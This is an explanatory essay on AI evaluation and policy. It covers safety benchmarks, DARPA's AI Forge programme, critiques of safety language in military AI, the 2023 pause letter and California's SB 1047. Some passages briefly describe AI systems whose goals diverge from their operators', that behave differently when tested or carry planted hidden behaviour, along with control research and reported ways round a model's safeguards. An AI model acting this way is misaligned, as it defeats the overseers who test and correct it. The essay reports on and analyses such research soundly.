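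METR's 2025 trial had found that AI slowed down programmers working on their own projects. The Princeton researchers used newer AI and worked on unfamiliar code, so the two results are compatible. The Princeton trial is weaker evidence, because the researchers were also the participants and did not check whether the reproduced results were correct. They also did not measure what a researcher learns by working through the code herself. Still, critics of benchmarks had published evidence that agents could do the benchmark's tasks and save people a lot of time on them.

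### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

If safety funders pay for tests that mostly track general capability, they may be paying for progress that would happen anyway. Richard Ren, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues examined this in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined common capability tests into a single score for each model, then checked how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability score. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

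Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods, and ETHICS, a test of moral judgments, had a correlation of about 0.8 with general capability. Developers could therefore report better "safety" mainly by building a more capable model, which is what the paper's title refers to. But resistance to jailbreaks did not generally improve with capability, and more capable models did worse, from a safety point of view, on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons. The models tested are now more than two years old.

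The charge applies to part of the Princeton work. Rabanser and colleagues base their whole predictability dimension on the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between an agent's confidence and the outcome. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a correlation of about 0.95 with general capability, compared with only about 0.2 for a purer measure of calibration. Suppose an agent reports its average success rate as its confidence on every task. It scores 0.76 on predictability if it succeeds 60% of the time and 0.91 if it succeeds 90% of the time, even though it is no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

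Rabanser and colleagues reply to a similar objection, that a capable enough model will automatically be reliable. They say this is true only if accuracy is perfect, and that two models with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. Their results largely support them, since discrimination on GAIA did not improve when accuracy did. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Joshua Vendrow and colleagues removed errors from 15 popular benchmarks and found that leading models still failed some elementary mathematics problems.

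A broader reply is that a property can matter even if it correlates with capability. A model that gives fewer false answers is safer to rely on, whatever caused the improvement. That is a good reason to measure the property, but a weaker reason for a charity to pay to improve it, because companies already profit from more accurate models. The charge is strongest against funders who treat a rising score as evidence that their money made AI safer, but the Princeton group has mostly reported which scores failed to rise.

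### Better tests as training targets

Developers can also use a good benchmark to decide what to work on. Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as targets for optimization and call reliability evaluation "a basis for accelerating model development, not a distraction from it." A skeptic who wants products that work would see this as a benefit, but a safety advocate who thinks AI is already advancing too fast would see it as a drawback.

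Open Philanthropy considered that downside before its 2023 call and decided that the benefits outweighed it. It had asked 47 people who worked on catastrophic AI risk whether the plan would do more harm than good. Of the 30 who answered, 25 were positive or leaned positive, and one leaned negative. Open Philanthropy did not survey skeptics, but they had less reason to object. Under the same call, it gave about $1 million for a software engineering benchmark led by Karthik Narasimhan, another Princeton computer scientist, who also develops agents.

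The best defence of funding public benchmarks is that companies would build private tests anyway, so a lack of public ones would leave outsiders knowing less about AI without slowing it down. This is plausible for reliability in customer service, where mistakes lose companies money. It is less reassuring for a benchmark of AI research, because an agent that improves on it might speed up the development of its successors. No study discussed here measures how much a public benchmark accelerates development, so Open Philanthropy's decision rested on judgment.

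### Whether the money changed the conclusions

Nothing in the group's 2026 papers or its funders' announcements indicates that funding changed its conclusions. The group argued in April 2024 that AI leaderboards were no longer useful, and that July it criticized agent benchmarks more broadly. Schmidt Sciences announced its grant in February 2025, and the group was still making much the same criticisms in 2026. This is fairly weak evidence of independence, since a researcher who softened a sentence to please a funder probably wouldn't leave a record of it.

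Funders have more obvious influence over what researchers study. Open Philanthropy funded a benchmark of AI research because it fears what will happen when AI can do that research, and the Princeton group took on the work without sharing that fear. The group also gets free use of models from OpenAI and Google, which is a more ordinary conflict of interest because it tests those companies' products. It has still reported similar reliability problems in models from all three companies it tested.

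Open Philanthropy hoped that a good benchmark would change minds, but there is little sign that this has happened. Agents essentially solved CORE-Bench, even after the group removed its flaws, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that a breakthrough in capability should not change anyone's view much. Poor reliability scores are just as unlikely to reassure safety advocates, who can reply that an unreliable agent is already dangerous and may become more so as it becomes reliable.

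## A national security programme adopts the shared priorities

Charities worried about catastrophic risk paid for much of the evaluation research that skeptics cite. In July 2025, the US government adopted part of the same agenda, but its aim was to win an AI race, chiefly against China.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* lists 15 subjects under innovation, one of its three pillars. One subject is "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs." AI control is research on keeping AI systems within the limits people set, even when nobody can fully trust the systems. The list also includes "Accelerate AI Adoption in Government" and "Drive Adoption of AI within the Department of Defense."

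Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump's sprawling artificial intelligence 'Action Plan'* quotes the reason for the research: technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output," which makes it hard to use advanced AI where lives are at stake. The Action Plan recommended that DARPA lead a research programme on the problem with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that tests AI models. It also recommended hackathons in which outside experts attack AI systems and report the flaws they find.

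A capability skeptic could have described the problem the same way. But skeptics mostly wanted to keep unreliable systems out of high-stakes work, while the government wanted to make them reliable enough to use there.

### Lobbying in the language of national security

The White House had asked the public what the plan should contain and received more than 10,000 comments. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025), an advocacy group that wants safeguards on AI, warned that within a few years the most capable models would probably be able to design devastating cyberattacks or synthesize deadly pathogens. It said terrorists could gain these abilities and hostile governments would try harder to steal American technology. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, also submitted recommendations. In May 2025 it published *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues,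 2025) to show funders and policymakers which technical research to pay for. *Expert Survey* called the subject "AI reliability and security."

Safety advocates hold all these fears, but the two groups expressed them in terms that an official with no interest in superintelligence could act on. It is hard to tell how much difference this made, because the Pentagon had been paying for explainable AI since 2017 and Amodei had published his appeal for interpretability research that April.

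Both groups welcomed the result. ARI's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* places the call for major investment in interpretability, control and robustness "at the heart" of the plan. This overstates the call's importance, since it was one of 15 subjects in one pillar, and a White House plan cannot appropriate money.

IAPS published reactions from its staff. Joe O'Brien, who had led the survey, welcomed the DARPA programme and hoped it would add topics that industry neglects, such as interactions among many AI agents. Jenny Marron noted that the three executive orders released with the plan dealt only with promoting and accelerating AI, and asked whether the security parts would get orders too. Oliver Guest and O'Brien criticized the emphasis on a race. They wrote that the United States and China might one day face the same competitor, "powerful AI systems operating outside of any human's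 control," and might need to agree on limits, such as keeping AI systems reasoning in human language.

IAPS therefore accepted the research without accepting the main reason for it, as Sunstein's judges do when they agree on a verdict for different reasons. But the government, unlike a fellow judge, would also choose the projects.

### Who set the questions

DARPA and NSF built a programme called AI Forge. In January 2026, they held a workshop with eight leading AI companies, the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies, and other government officials. DARPA's *AI Forge* report, released that June, lists the 15 research challenges the participants agreed on, five each for interpretability, control and adversarial robustness.

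Most of the people who chose the questions therefore sell or buy AI. DARPA names no independent evaluator or civil society group among the participants, though the leading companies employ many safety advocates.

Matthew Marge, who manages the programme, explained to a conference of dialogue researchers in August why public money is needed. He said companies optimize for speed and usefulness, while national security needs systems that people can trust under attack, and "the market will not solve this organically" (Marge (2026), in *Frontier AI for National Security*). This is a good argument for public funding, since a government has to pay for research it needs if no customer will. But it applies less well to some of the challenges, because airlines and banks also want agents that stay within their instructions, and AI companies already spend heavily on interpretability.

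NSF says the programme's hypothesis is that such research can speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies. On its *AI Forge* web page, DARPA tells AI companies that taking part will "expand national security credibility" and give them help from talented university researchers.

The programme's funding is modest. DARPA expected to make several awards a year of $750,000 to $3 million or more, each for up to 12 months, according to *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information it sent to universities on June 1. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, on the programme's contractor-run website, gives a limit of $1.5 million per project for the first cycle, with computing time on top of that. Ten projects at the limit would cost $15 million. DARPA spent more than $2 billion on an earlier AI campaign, begun in 2018, according to its *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence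 for national security*.

DARPA has published no total budget for AI Forge. In August 2026, after applications for the first cycle had closed (GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*), the site listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no results. For now, people can judge the programme only by its questions.

The programme's rules also limit who can do the research. Only US universities and military academies may apply, so METR, for example, could join only as a subcontractor. Each university may submit one proposal per cycle, on one challenge, so a university with several strong AI groups has to pick one. Lead researchers must be US citizens or permanent residents. But DARPA wants the results released under permissive open-source licences, so people in either camp could use them.

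### The same research, with a mission attached

Both camps would recognize a good deal in the report.

| Strand | Close to what skeptics want | Close to what safety advocates want | What the military adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretability | Checks on automated explanations, which may be fluent but false | The internal causes of a model's decisions | Explanations suited to the operator's job |
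| Control | Tests that predict performance outside the laboratory | Preventing "failures of intent" and detecting deception | Safeguards that do not slow the mission |
| Adversarial robustness | Benchmarks based on realistic attacks | Finding hidden behaviour planted during training | Systems that keep adapting during a conflict |

Some passages address complaints already made by people with no connection to the Pentagon. DARPA wants to replace the fragile claim that a system "works in the lab" with evidence about how it behaves when conditions suddenly change, and to estimate the risk of rare catastrophes as well as average performance. Narayanan and Kapoor have asked for much the same. Gilmer complained in 2018 that research on adversarial examples rarely specified a realistic attacker, and DARPA now requires researchers working on corrupted training data to specify the threats they are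 considering.

DARPA addresses safety advocates' concerns in language that would have seemed eccentric in a Pentagon document ten years ago. It describes AI systems whose learned goals diverge from what their operators want, and systems that behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. One of its aims is to lay the groundwork for human control over "future, more capable AI systems."

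The military adds conditions to the shared priorities. Several challenges call for safeguards that work "without degrading" the mission, and another calls for records of a system's components that are compatible with rapid deployment. Suppose a model sorts 1,000 satellite photographs an hour and gets 50 wrong. If it passes the 200 it is least sure of to an analyst, the errors fall to 10, but the team gets through only 700 photographs an hour. A skeptic would call this an improvement, as would a safety advocate, who wants the model to flag its uncertainty. Whether it degrades the mission depends on how much the commander values speed, which the report doesn't specify.

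Continual learning means that a system keeps learning from new data while people use it, instead of staying fixed until its developers retrain it. In the report, DARPA has already decided that "the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks," and it asks researchers to make continual learning secure.

There is a real argument for continual learning. Parnas had warned that an enemy could change its decoys on the day of battle, and a system that cannot adapt might then fail. But continual learning undermines much of the other work in the programme. If a system changes after a test, the result becomes weaker evidence about it, whether the tester was looking for ordinary mistakes or hidden aims. An enemy can also feed the system misleading data, as DARPA acknowledges at length. A finding that such systems should stay out of combat would be useful, but the challenge as written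 does not call for one.

DARPA revises the list every six months. For the second cycle, GovSignals lists nine challenges. Their headings do not mention continual learning, but they include controlling AI that carries out research and development on its own, which is very close to what METR was set up to watch for. A fourth strand, assurance, concerns whether people can justify continued trust in a system "for a particular mission as conditions change." Judging by the headings, the new list is closer to both camps' priorities than the previous one, though it still uses the word "mission" often.

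### A very small survey of experts

The IAPS survey gives a rough idea of what specialists would have chosen. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research, and 53 did so, each rating only the areas they knew. They scored each area's importance and tractability from 1 to 5. The importance score was how far they agreed that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability score was how far they agreed that spending about $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get what they call the area's promise, which has a maximum of 25.

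Research on how new abilities emerge as models grow ranked first, with a score of 21.25. Three people rated its importance, all at 5, and four rated its tractability. If one more person had rated its importance at 3, the average would have dropped to 4.5 and the score to 19.1, which would have tied it for fourth place. None of the top 15 areas had more than 16 ratings, and several had three or four. Respondents also chose which areas to rate, so enthusiasts may have rated their own work. The ranking is therefore almost worthless for comparing neighbouring entries. The broad pattern, in which six of the top ten areas concern evaluations of dangerous abilities, is more believable.

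Seven of the survey's top 15 areas have clear counterparts in AI Forge's first 15 challenges, based on a rough match by topic. These include monitoring agents, testing for deception, validating interpretability methods and securing groups of AI agents (part of what O'Brien had asked for). Another three have partial counterparts. The five without one are forecasting new abilities, testing whether models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, testing models' hacking skills, measuring the resulting cyber threat, and handling conflicts between different people's values.

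Safety advocates lose most from these gaps, because they want dangerous-capability tests to warn them of risks. CAISI does some of this testing separately, so leaving it out of AI Forge is less serious than it looks. The lack of forecasting is harder to justify, since a programme that updates its questions every six months would benefit from knowing what models will be able to do by the next update.

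The programme also omits other research that skeptics want, most of which the survey left out too because it covered only technical work on or around the model. None of the challenges tests whether analysts or officers do their jobs better with AI than without it, which a trial like METR's could measure. None addresses Rudin's question of when a simpler program would do as well. The explanations are for operators and auditors, so a person whom a system wrongly identifies as a threat gets no more from this research than the prisoner got from DARPA's previous explanation programme.

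Survey respondents also rated supply-chain security and the detection of poisoned data as important, but gave them only 3 out of 5 for tractability, a neutral answer on whether $10 million over two years would achieve much. AI Forge has challenges on closely related problems, but limited first-cycle projects to $1.5 million over one year. A single project therefore seems unlikely to do more than make a start, although several teams may work on the same problem and only a handful of people answered those survey questions.

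### Two institutes drop the word "safety"

In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June, the US Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute CAISI. The AI Forge website now calls the American office the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, so its name may have changed again.

*AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), from the US advocacy group Center for AI Policy, warned of a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus." Safety means preventing harm in general, including harm from faulty equipment, while security usually implies an attacker. By that distinction, the hospital tool that missed most cases of sepsis was a safety problem, and a user tricking a chatbot into helping with a weapon is a security problem.

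The new names could therefore hurt skeptics more than safety advocates, since the ordinary unreliability that concerns skeptics involves no attacker. Safety advocates can fit much of their concern under "security" by treating the AI system itself as the possible attacker, as AI control researchers do. The British institute has continued in this direction, and O'Brien and colleagues list its staff among the supporters of control research. The institute explicitly gave up work on bias and freedom of speech, which matters most to people concerned with present harms.

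In the United States, the Commerce Department told CAISI to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to assess foreign AI systems as well as American ones. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) lists CAISI's published work on three Chinese models, which consists of evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and a preliminary assessment, made jointly with the British institute, of Kimi K3's hacking abilities. CAISI also tests American systems, and OpenAI and Anthropic both described working with it in 2025, but the published evaluations suit a government that wants to know how China's AI is progressing.

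The Wilson Center could find no public evidence of how agencies use these evaluations when they buy AI or protect infrastructure. It partly excuses the agencies because the AI industry is unsure what benchmarks mean. Skeptics would accept that excuse, and might add that this uncertainty is a reason to measure something else.

The Wilson Center's audit covers the whole action plan up to August 27, 2026. Of 103 recommendations, the administration had completed a public output for seven, partly carried out 54 and begun work on nine. The auditors could not verify anything for the other 33. Most of the evidence of progress is guidance, calls for proposals and announcements, and the record is strongest where an agency can satisfy a recommendation by publishing a document. AI Forge fits this pattern so far.

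The audit describes one case in which the race shaped the response to a safety finding. In June 2026, after Anthropic's partners reported ways to get around the safeguards on its Mythos/Fable system, the administration temporarily limited non-Americans' access to it. Safety advocates had long wanted governments to act on such findings, but the restriction addressed only misuse by foreigners, and the same methods would work for an American criminal.

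### Borrowed words and lower standards

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, think this kind of bargain has already done damage. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they argue that AI companies and safety organizations have made it easier for untested AI to enter military use by taking over the vocabulary of safety engineering and changing what the words mean.

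Khlaaf and West start from the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project who later helped to found the study of nuclear risk. Starr held that experts should measure a risk, but that in a democracy the public and its representatives decide how much of it to accept. He regarded experts who take over that decision as a sign of autocracy. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about one death per 10,000 people per year. Khlaaf and West write that no public body has set a comparable limit for AI, so the companies set their own, and that fears of China and of human extinction help the companies justify moving fast.

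Khlaaf and West's main example of a changed meaning is "safety case." To an engineer, it is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. Someone else has already decided what counts as acceptable. They object that Google DeepMind's framework uses a safety case to help set the target that the safety case is supposed to meet. Other developers propose to show that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe," without defining the catastrophe or giving a probability. In computer security, "red-teaming" means a staged attack that tests whether an organization notices and responds, but AI developers use the term for attempts to get harmful outputs from a model.

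Older safety standards are much more exact. Khlaaf and West reproduce one that grades protective systems by how often they fail when needed. A standard statistical calculation shows how many tests in a row a system would have to pass before an engineer could be 95% confident that it met each level:

| Safety integrity level | Chance of failure when needed | Tests without a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
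| 1 | 1% to 10% | about 30 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | about 300 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | about 30,000 |

The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the system stays the same, so a system that learns continually would need a different kind of evidence. Engineers also rarely reach the higher levels by testing alone. They analyse how each part can fail and add backups, which requires understanding how the system works. This gives skeptics a practical reason to want interpretability, even if they don't worry about hidden aims.

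Khlaaf and West also reject the comparison with human performance on which Arkin based his case for military robots. They argue that AI systems fail in ways that are unpredictably different from human failures. To take an invented example, suppose 1,000 analysts each misjudge an alarm on 2% of days, independently of one another, so about 20 are wrong on a typical day. Copies of a single model then replace them all. The model is wrong on only 1% of days, but every copy makes the same mistake at once. A comparison of averages would favour the model, since the average falls from 20 errors a day to 10, but it would not show that all 1,000 copies are wrong on about one day in a hundred.

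The skeptics' deepest disagreement with the safety camp is about intent. Alignment research is about whether a system does what people want, while safety engineering is about whether anyone gets hurt, including when the system does exactly what its operator wanted. AI Forge's definition of control, in which systems "reliably execute human intent," fits alignment rather than safety engineering, because a drone that obeys a reckless order would meet it.

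The evidence for changed meanings is good, but the claim that military standards have fallen as a result is less secure. The main military example is Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group supposed to work out how to evaluate generative AI. It chose broad tests of capability over established methods, and its work ended with the creation of a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation." This shows that officials preferred speed, but they might have done so without the influence of AI safety. Khlaaf and West quote Vice President JD Vance dismissing "hand-wringing about safety," which suggests that some officials wanted less of the safety camp's language. Khlaaf and West reply that the redefinition made the word "safety" easy to dismiss because people no longer connected it with reliable power plants, which is plausible but hard to test.

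They also lump AI companies and safety groups together too much. A company that sells models to the military gains directly from a weak standard. IAPS, which gains nothing from a bad weapon, asked for realistic test sites and for outside experts to check the vendors' own evaluations. But it too praised the Pentagon's planned proving ground as a step toward "effectively deploying advanced AI in national security contexts," so the criticism partly applies to it.

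AI Forge, which came a year later, partly addresses their complaint. In its reports, the programme calls for evidence that officials can use to certify a system, and its second-cycle challenges tie trust to a particular mission. But the first 15 challenges include no figure for acceptable risk and do not address who should set one.

### Useful whoever pays

A different view is that research on these problems helps people whatever the sponsor's reasons. If the Pentagon is going to use advanced AI anyway, it is better that somebody has worked on detecting deception first. In June 2026, *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* shared DARPA's call on LessWrong, a forum with many alignment researchers. The post's introduction called the programme "a crucial step" toward getting alignment research into government and military applications.

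The Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, gives a technical reason to expect some benefit (CNAS, 2026). A model that an enemy has tampered with may behave much like one that has developed the wrong goals by itself, and many of the same tools can detect and limit both problems. A safety advocate could therefore take money to work on tampering and also make progress on misalignment. CNAS also explains that the overlap is incomplete, because misalignment can arise in training without any enemy and may get worse as systems become more capable. A programme that looks mainly for sabotage could miss it.

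Open licences strengthen this reply, because a hospital could use a testing method that DARPA paid for. But Khlaaf and West worry less about whether the research is true than about what officials will approve because of it, and the reply doesn't address that concern. Directive 3000.09 already makes testing a step toward deploying autonomous weapons, and more impressive tests can help weak systems pass review as well as strong ones. DARPA wants results credible enough to support decisions to deploy, but it has not said that a bad result would stop a deployment.

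## From research priority to legal duty

Nobody has to act on what AI Forge finds, but a law can make a company pay for tests, open its records to an auditor and hold back a model that looks too dangerous. Lawmakers have to decide which systems and harms the law covers, and people who agree on a line of research may disagree about that.

### A pause, and a request for research

On March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The letter eventually collected 31,810 signatures. In its 2015 letter, the institute had asked only for research. In 2023 it asked for research again, to make existing systems "more accurate, safe, interpretable, transparent, robust, aligned, trustworthy, and loyal," but also for outside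 audits, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research.

Gary Marcus signed it, although he thought language models had little to do with AGI. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, he explained that he feared "mediocre AI," meaning unreliable software that huge numbers of people use and that can act on other computer systems. He thought the damage a system can do depends more on its access than on its intelligence, just as a fool with the nuclear codes is more dangerous than a genius without them.

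This rationale fits the letter's requests for research and oversight better than its call for a pause. GPT-4 was already on sale, and six months without a successor would not have made it more reliable. In a later post, *The Open Letter Controversy*, Marcus conceded that the letter was "hypey" but stressed that it called for more research and that people who were not natural allies had signed it. He and Yoshua Bengio, for example, had held a heated public debate in 2019. Two months after the letter, Marcus did not sign a one-sentence statement about "the risk of extinction" from AI (Taipei Times, 2023). That statement proposed no particular research or rule, and it gave only the safety advocates' rationale.

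The letter's first reference was to *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and a colleague. The paper describes a language model as a system that strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning. Its authors rejected the letter. Mitchell told Reuters that the letter took questionable ideas for granted and that ignoring present harms was a privilege some people didn't have (Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). The group's joint response condemned the letter's "fearmongering" and "AI hype," according to Marketplace's *Do we have an AI hype problem?*

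In the same response, the group asked for laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs and holding them accountable for what their products produce. They also agreed with the letter's proposal to label synthetic media. But they could not sign only for the demands they shared, because signing an open letter also endorses its reasons, and signers cannot write a separate opinion as Sunstein's judges can when they join a verdict.

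The pause never happened, and according to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, the letter had no effect on the industry's pace.

### Do warnings sell AI?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also rejected the letter. In AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, they called it "criti-hype," a term associated with Lee Vinsel, who appears in Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*. Criti-hype attacks a technology while exaggerating its power. For example, the letter relied on OpenAI's own report to claim that AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks," so readers could mistake the company's claim for confirmation from a critic.

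Narayanan and Kapoor thought this helped companies by making the product look extraordinary and giving them an excuse for secrecy. OpenAI, for example, had cited the danger of misuse when it disclosed so little about GPT-4. Meanwhile, ordinary errors got less attention. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found mistakes in 41 of them. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted regulators to treat AI as a matter of product safety and consumer protection, with different rules for search engines, personal assistants and medical tools.

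Alex Hanna and Bender extended the argument to lawmakers in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, arguing that talk of extinction steers regulation toward imaginary scenarios and away from wrongful arrests and discrimination. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* contrasts AI companies with tobacco companies, which delayed regulation by asking for more evidence of present harm. It argues that AI executives get a similar benefit by pointing to future harm. Bender repeated the charge in May 2026, telling the BBC that the companies' warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" (Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026)).

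The journalist Garrison Lovely (2024) tested the charge in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* by looking at who gives the warnings. If fear sold AI, most technology executives should be spreading it, but Lovely found the opposite. Microsoft's Satya Nadella was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving, Amazon's Jeff Bezos called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang compared AI to a microwave oven. Sam Altman did warn of extinction in 2015 but played down the risk as OpenAI grew. *AI CEOs are not saying it's dangerous just to hype their*, a LessWrong post, adds that the fears are older than the companies and that some people gave up a great deal to voice them. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, was prepared to lose millions of dollars in OpenAI shares.

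These replies refute the claim that companies invented the danger as advertising, but not the weaker claim that a sincere warning can also help sell a product. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian MPs that the "PR stunt" theory was false, but acknowledged that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate (openparliament.ca). If Anyone Builds It's *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders* makes the more basic point that an executive's motives are not evidence of how a very capable machine would behave.

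Hanna and Bender's 2024 claim that language models lacked the ability to reason has aged badly, since AI systems have now proved famous theorems. Their complaints that companies withhold training data and use tests with poor construct validity have held up much better.

By September 2026, opponents of regulation were also dismissing the warnings as manipulation. After Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew enormous attention, dozens of Twitter accounts attacked people who warn about AI. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) collected more than 10,000 of their posts and linked many of the accounts to the AI industry, its political groups and the White House. A few belonged to people on the left who call safety fears industry hype. Johnston searched for accounts already making these attacks, so the collection identifies the loudest critics but doesn't measure how common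 their view is. Bender wanted attention to shift to stricter rules on present harms, whereas the industry groups wanted no new rules.

### What SB 1047 would have required

The alliance faced its hardest test in August 2024, when California's legislature passed State Senator Scott Wiener's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). The bill covered AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million, along with expensive modifications of them.

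Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a written safety plan, a testing procedure and the ability to shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause "critical harm" and record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The developer would have been barred from releasing the model if the risk was unreasonable. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours, and would have been barred from punishing employees who reported dangers.

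Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from a model acting with little supervision, if the same act by a person would be a serious crime, and other harms of similar severity.

The bill put the safety advocates' rationale into legal terms. Some of its duties, especially the repeatable tests, would also have served skeptics, although it did not require developers to publish the test records. It would not have covered Epic's sepsis tool, which was far too small and would not have caused a single failure costing $500 million.

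The price condition also meant that, as computing prices fell, a developer could have trained an equally dangerous model without any of these duties. If a training run cost $120 million and the price of computing then fell by 30% a year, the same run would cost about $59 million two years later, well below the $100 million threshold. A state agency could have updated the threshold for computing operations, but only the legislature could have changed the price threshold, apart from adjustments for inflation.

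### The skeptics divide

The bill's supporters were a mixed group. *SB 1047 was vetoed, but public commentary now can assist* lists labour unions, more than 180 artists, the National Organization for Women, several start-ups and Elon Musk. Anthropic thought the bill was good on balance. Bengio supported it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another prominent scientist who warns about AI. Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed it.

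Marcus backed the bill even after late amendments that he said broke his heart. In *Why California’s AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, he wrote that the amendments had removed a new state agency and the certification of safety tests under penalty of perjury, and had replaced a demand for "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with a duty to take "reasonable care." He complained that the state could now act only after something terrible had happened. This was slightly overstated, since the final text let the attorney general seek penalties over an imminent threat to public safety, and Carnegie Endowment (2024) notes that it also authorized court orders.

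Marcus supported the bill for reasons that did not depend on superintelligence. He hoped developers would take more care if they knew courts could hold them liable, and he valued the bill's protection for whistleblowers. He also feared that if the bill failed, everyone would conclude that large technology companies always win.

Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from California, objected that the bill was skewed toward "hypothetical existential risks" and neglected misinformation, discrimination and lost jobs. Marcus agreed that it was too narrow. They disagreed about whether a narrow law makes a broader one more likely. Marcus worried that legislators would think they had dealt with AI, but he still thought a first step was better than none.

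Yann LeCun, like Marcus, thinks language models are a detour on the way to AGI. He opposed the bill, which he thought rested on an illusion of existential risk. He also worked for Meta, which the bill would have regulated. A commenter on Marcus's post, who stated no stake in the bill, made the skeptical case more sharply. The commenter wrote that by regulating models according to their size, California would be certifying that they were as powerful as their makers claimed, which made the bill "a gift to the industry." The commenter also expected auditors to collect large fees for work of little value.

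The second complaint is stronger than the first. A government can require a safety test without predicting the result, just as a building inspector can check for fire hazards without predicting a fire. But an auditor needs a standard to check against, and measurement of AI systems was so crude in 2024 that Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground*, called for much more investment in it. Their article, published the day before the State Assembly passed the bill, proposed audits, incident reports, disclosure and clear liability as policies that people worried about extinction and people worried about present harms could support, "each for their own reasons."

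The shutdown duty caused a different split. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, argued that nobody would build on an openly released model that its developer might switch off, and that universities would suffer most (Carnegie Endowment). She was partly misreading the bill. A committee of the California State Assembly pointed out that developers had to be able to shut down only the models they controlled, so a downloaded copy would contain no kill switch. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* lists the kill switch among four widely misrepresented provisions.

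However, a developer would still have had to consider what other people might do with modified copies, which could make it reluctant to release a model openly. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) proposed regulating only deployment, meaning the use of a model in a service or product, and not the release of models. That suits a skeptic who thinks most harm comes from careless use, but it appeals much less to a safety advocate, because a developer can't take back a dangerous model once people have downloaded it.

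### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, while applying strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one. Narayanan and Kapoor had made a similar argument in 2023. Newsom also warned, as a safety advocate might, that smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous, so a law aimed at the largest could give the public "a false sense of security."

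Newsom rejected a narrow bill with two objections that are both reasons for a broader law. He had signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the previous month, so he was not against all regulation. But in 2025 he vetoed a bill that would have made employers tell workers and applicants when they used AI in decisions such as hiring and firing, the kind of bill his 2024 message seemed to favour. Lovely attributes the 2024 veto to pressure from politicians and industry.

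Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, gave a safety advocate's answer to the argument about use. He argues that if the state doesn't require developers to build safe systems, it has to restrict what people do with unsafe ones, and it can't enforce those restrictions. This is convincing for a model that acts on its own or that anyone can copy, but less so for a model used by a hospital or an employer, which a regulator can inspect.

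### What survived

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Its leaders included Li, who had opposed SB 1047. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was meant to carry out the group's recommendations, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only cautious support, was the first major developer to endorse SB 53 (KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*).

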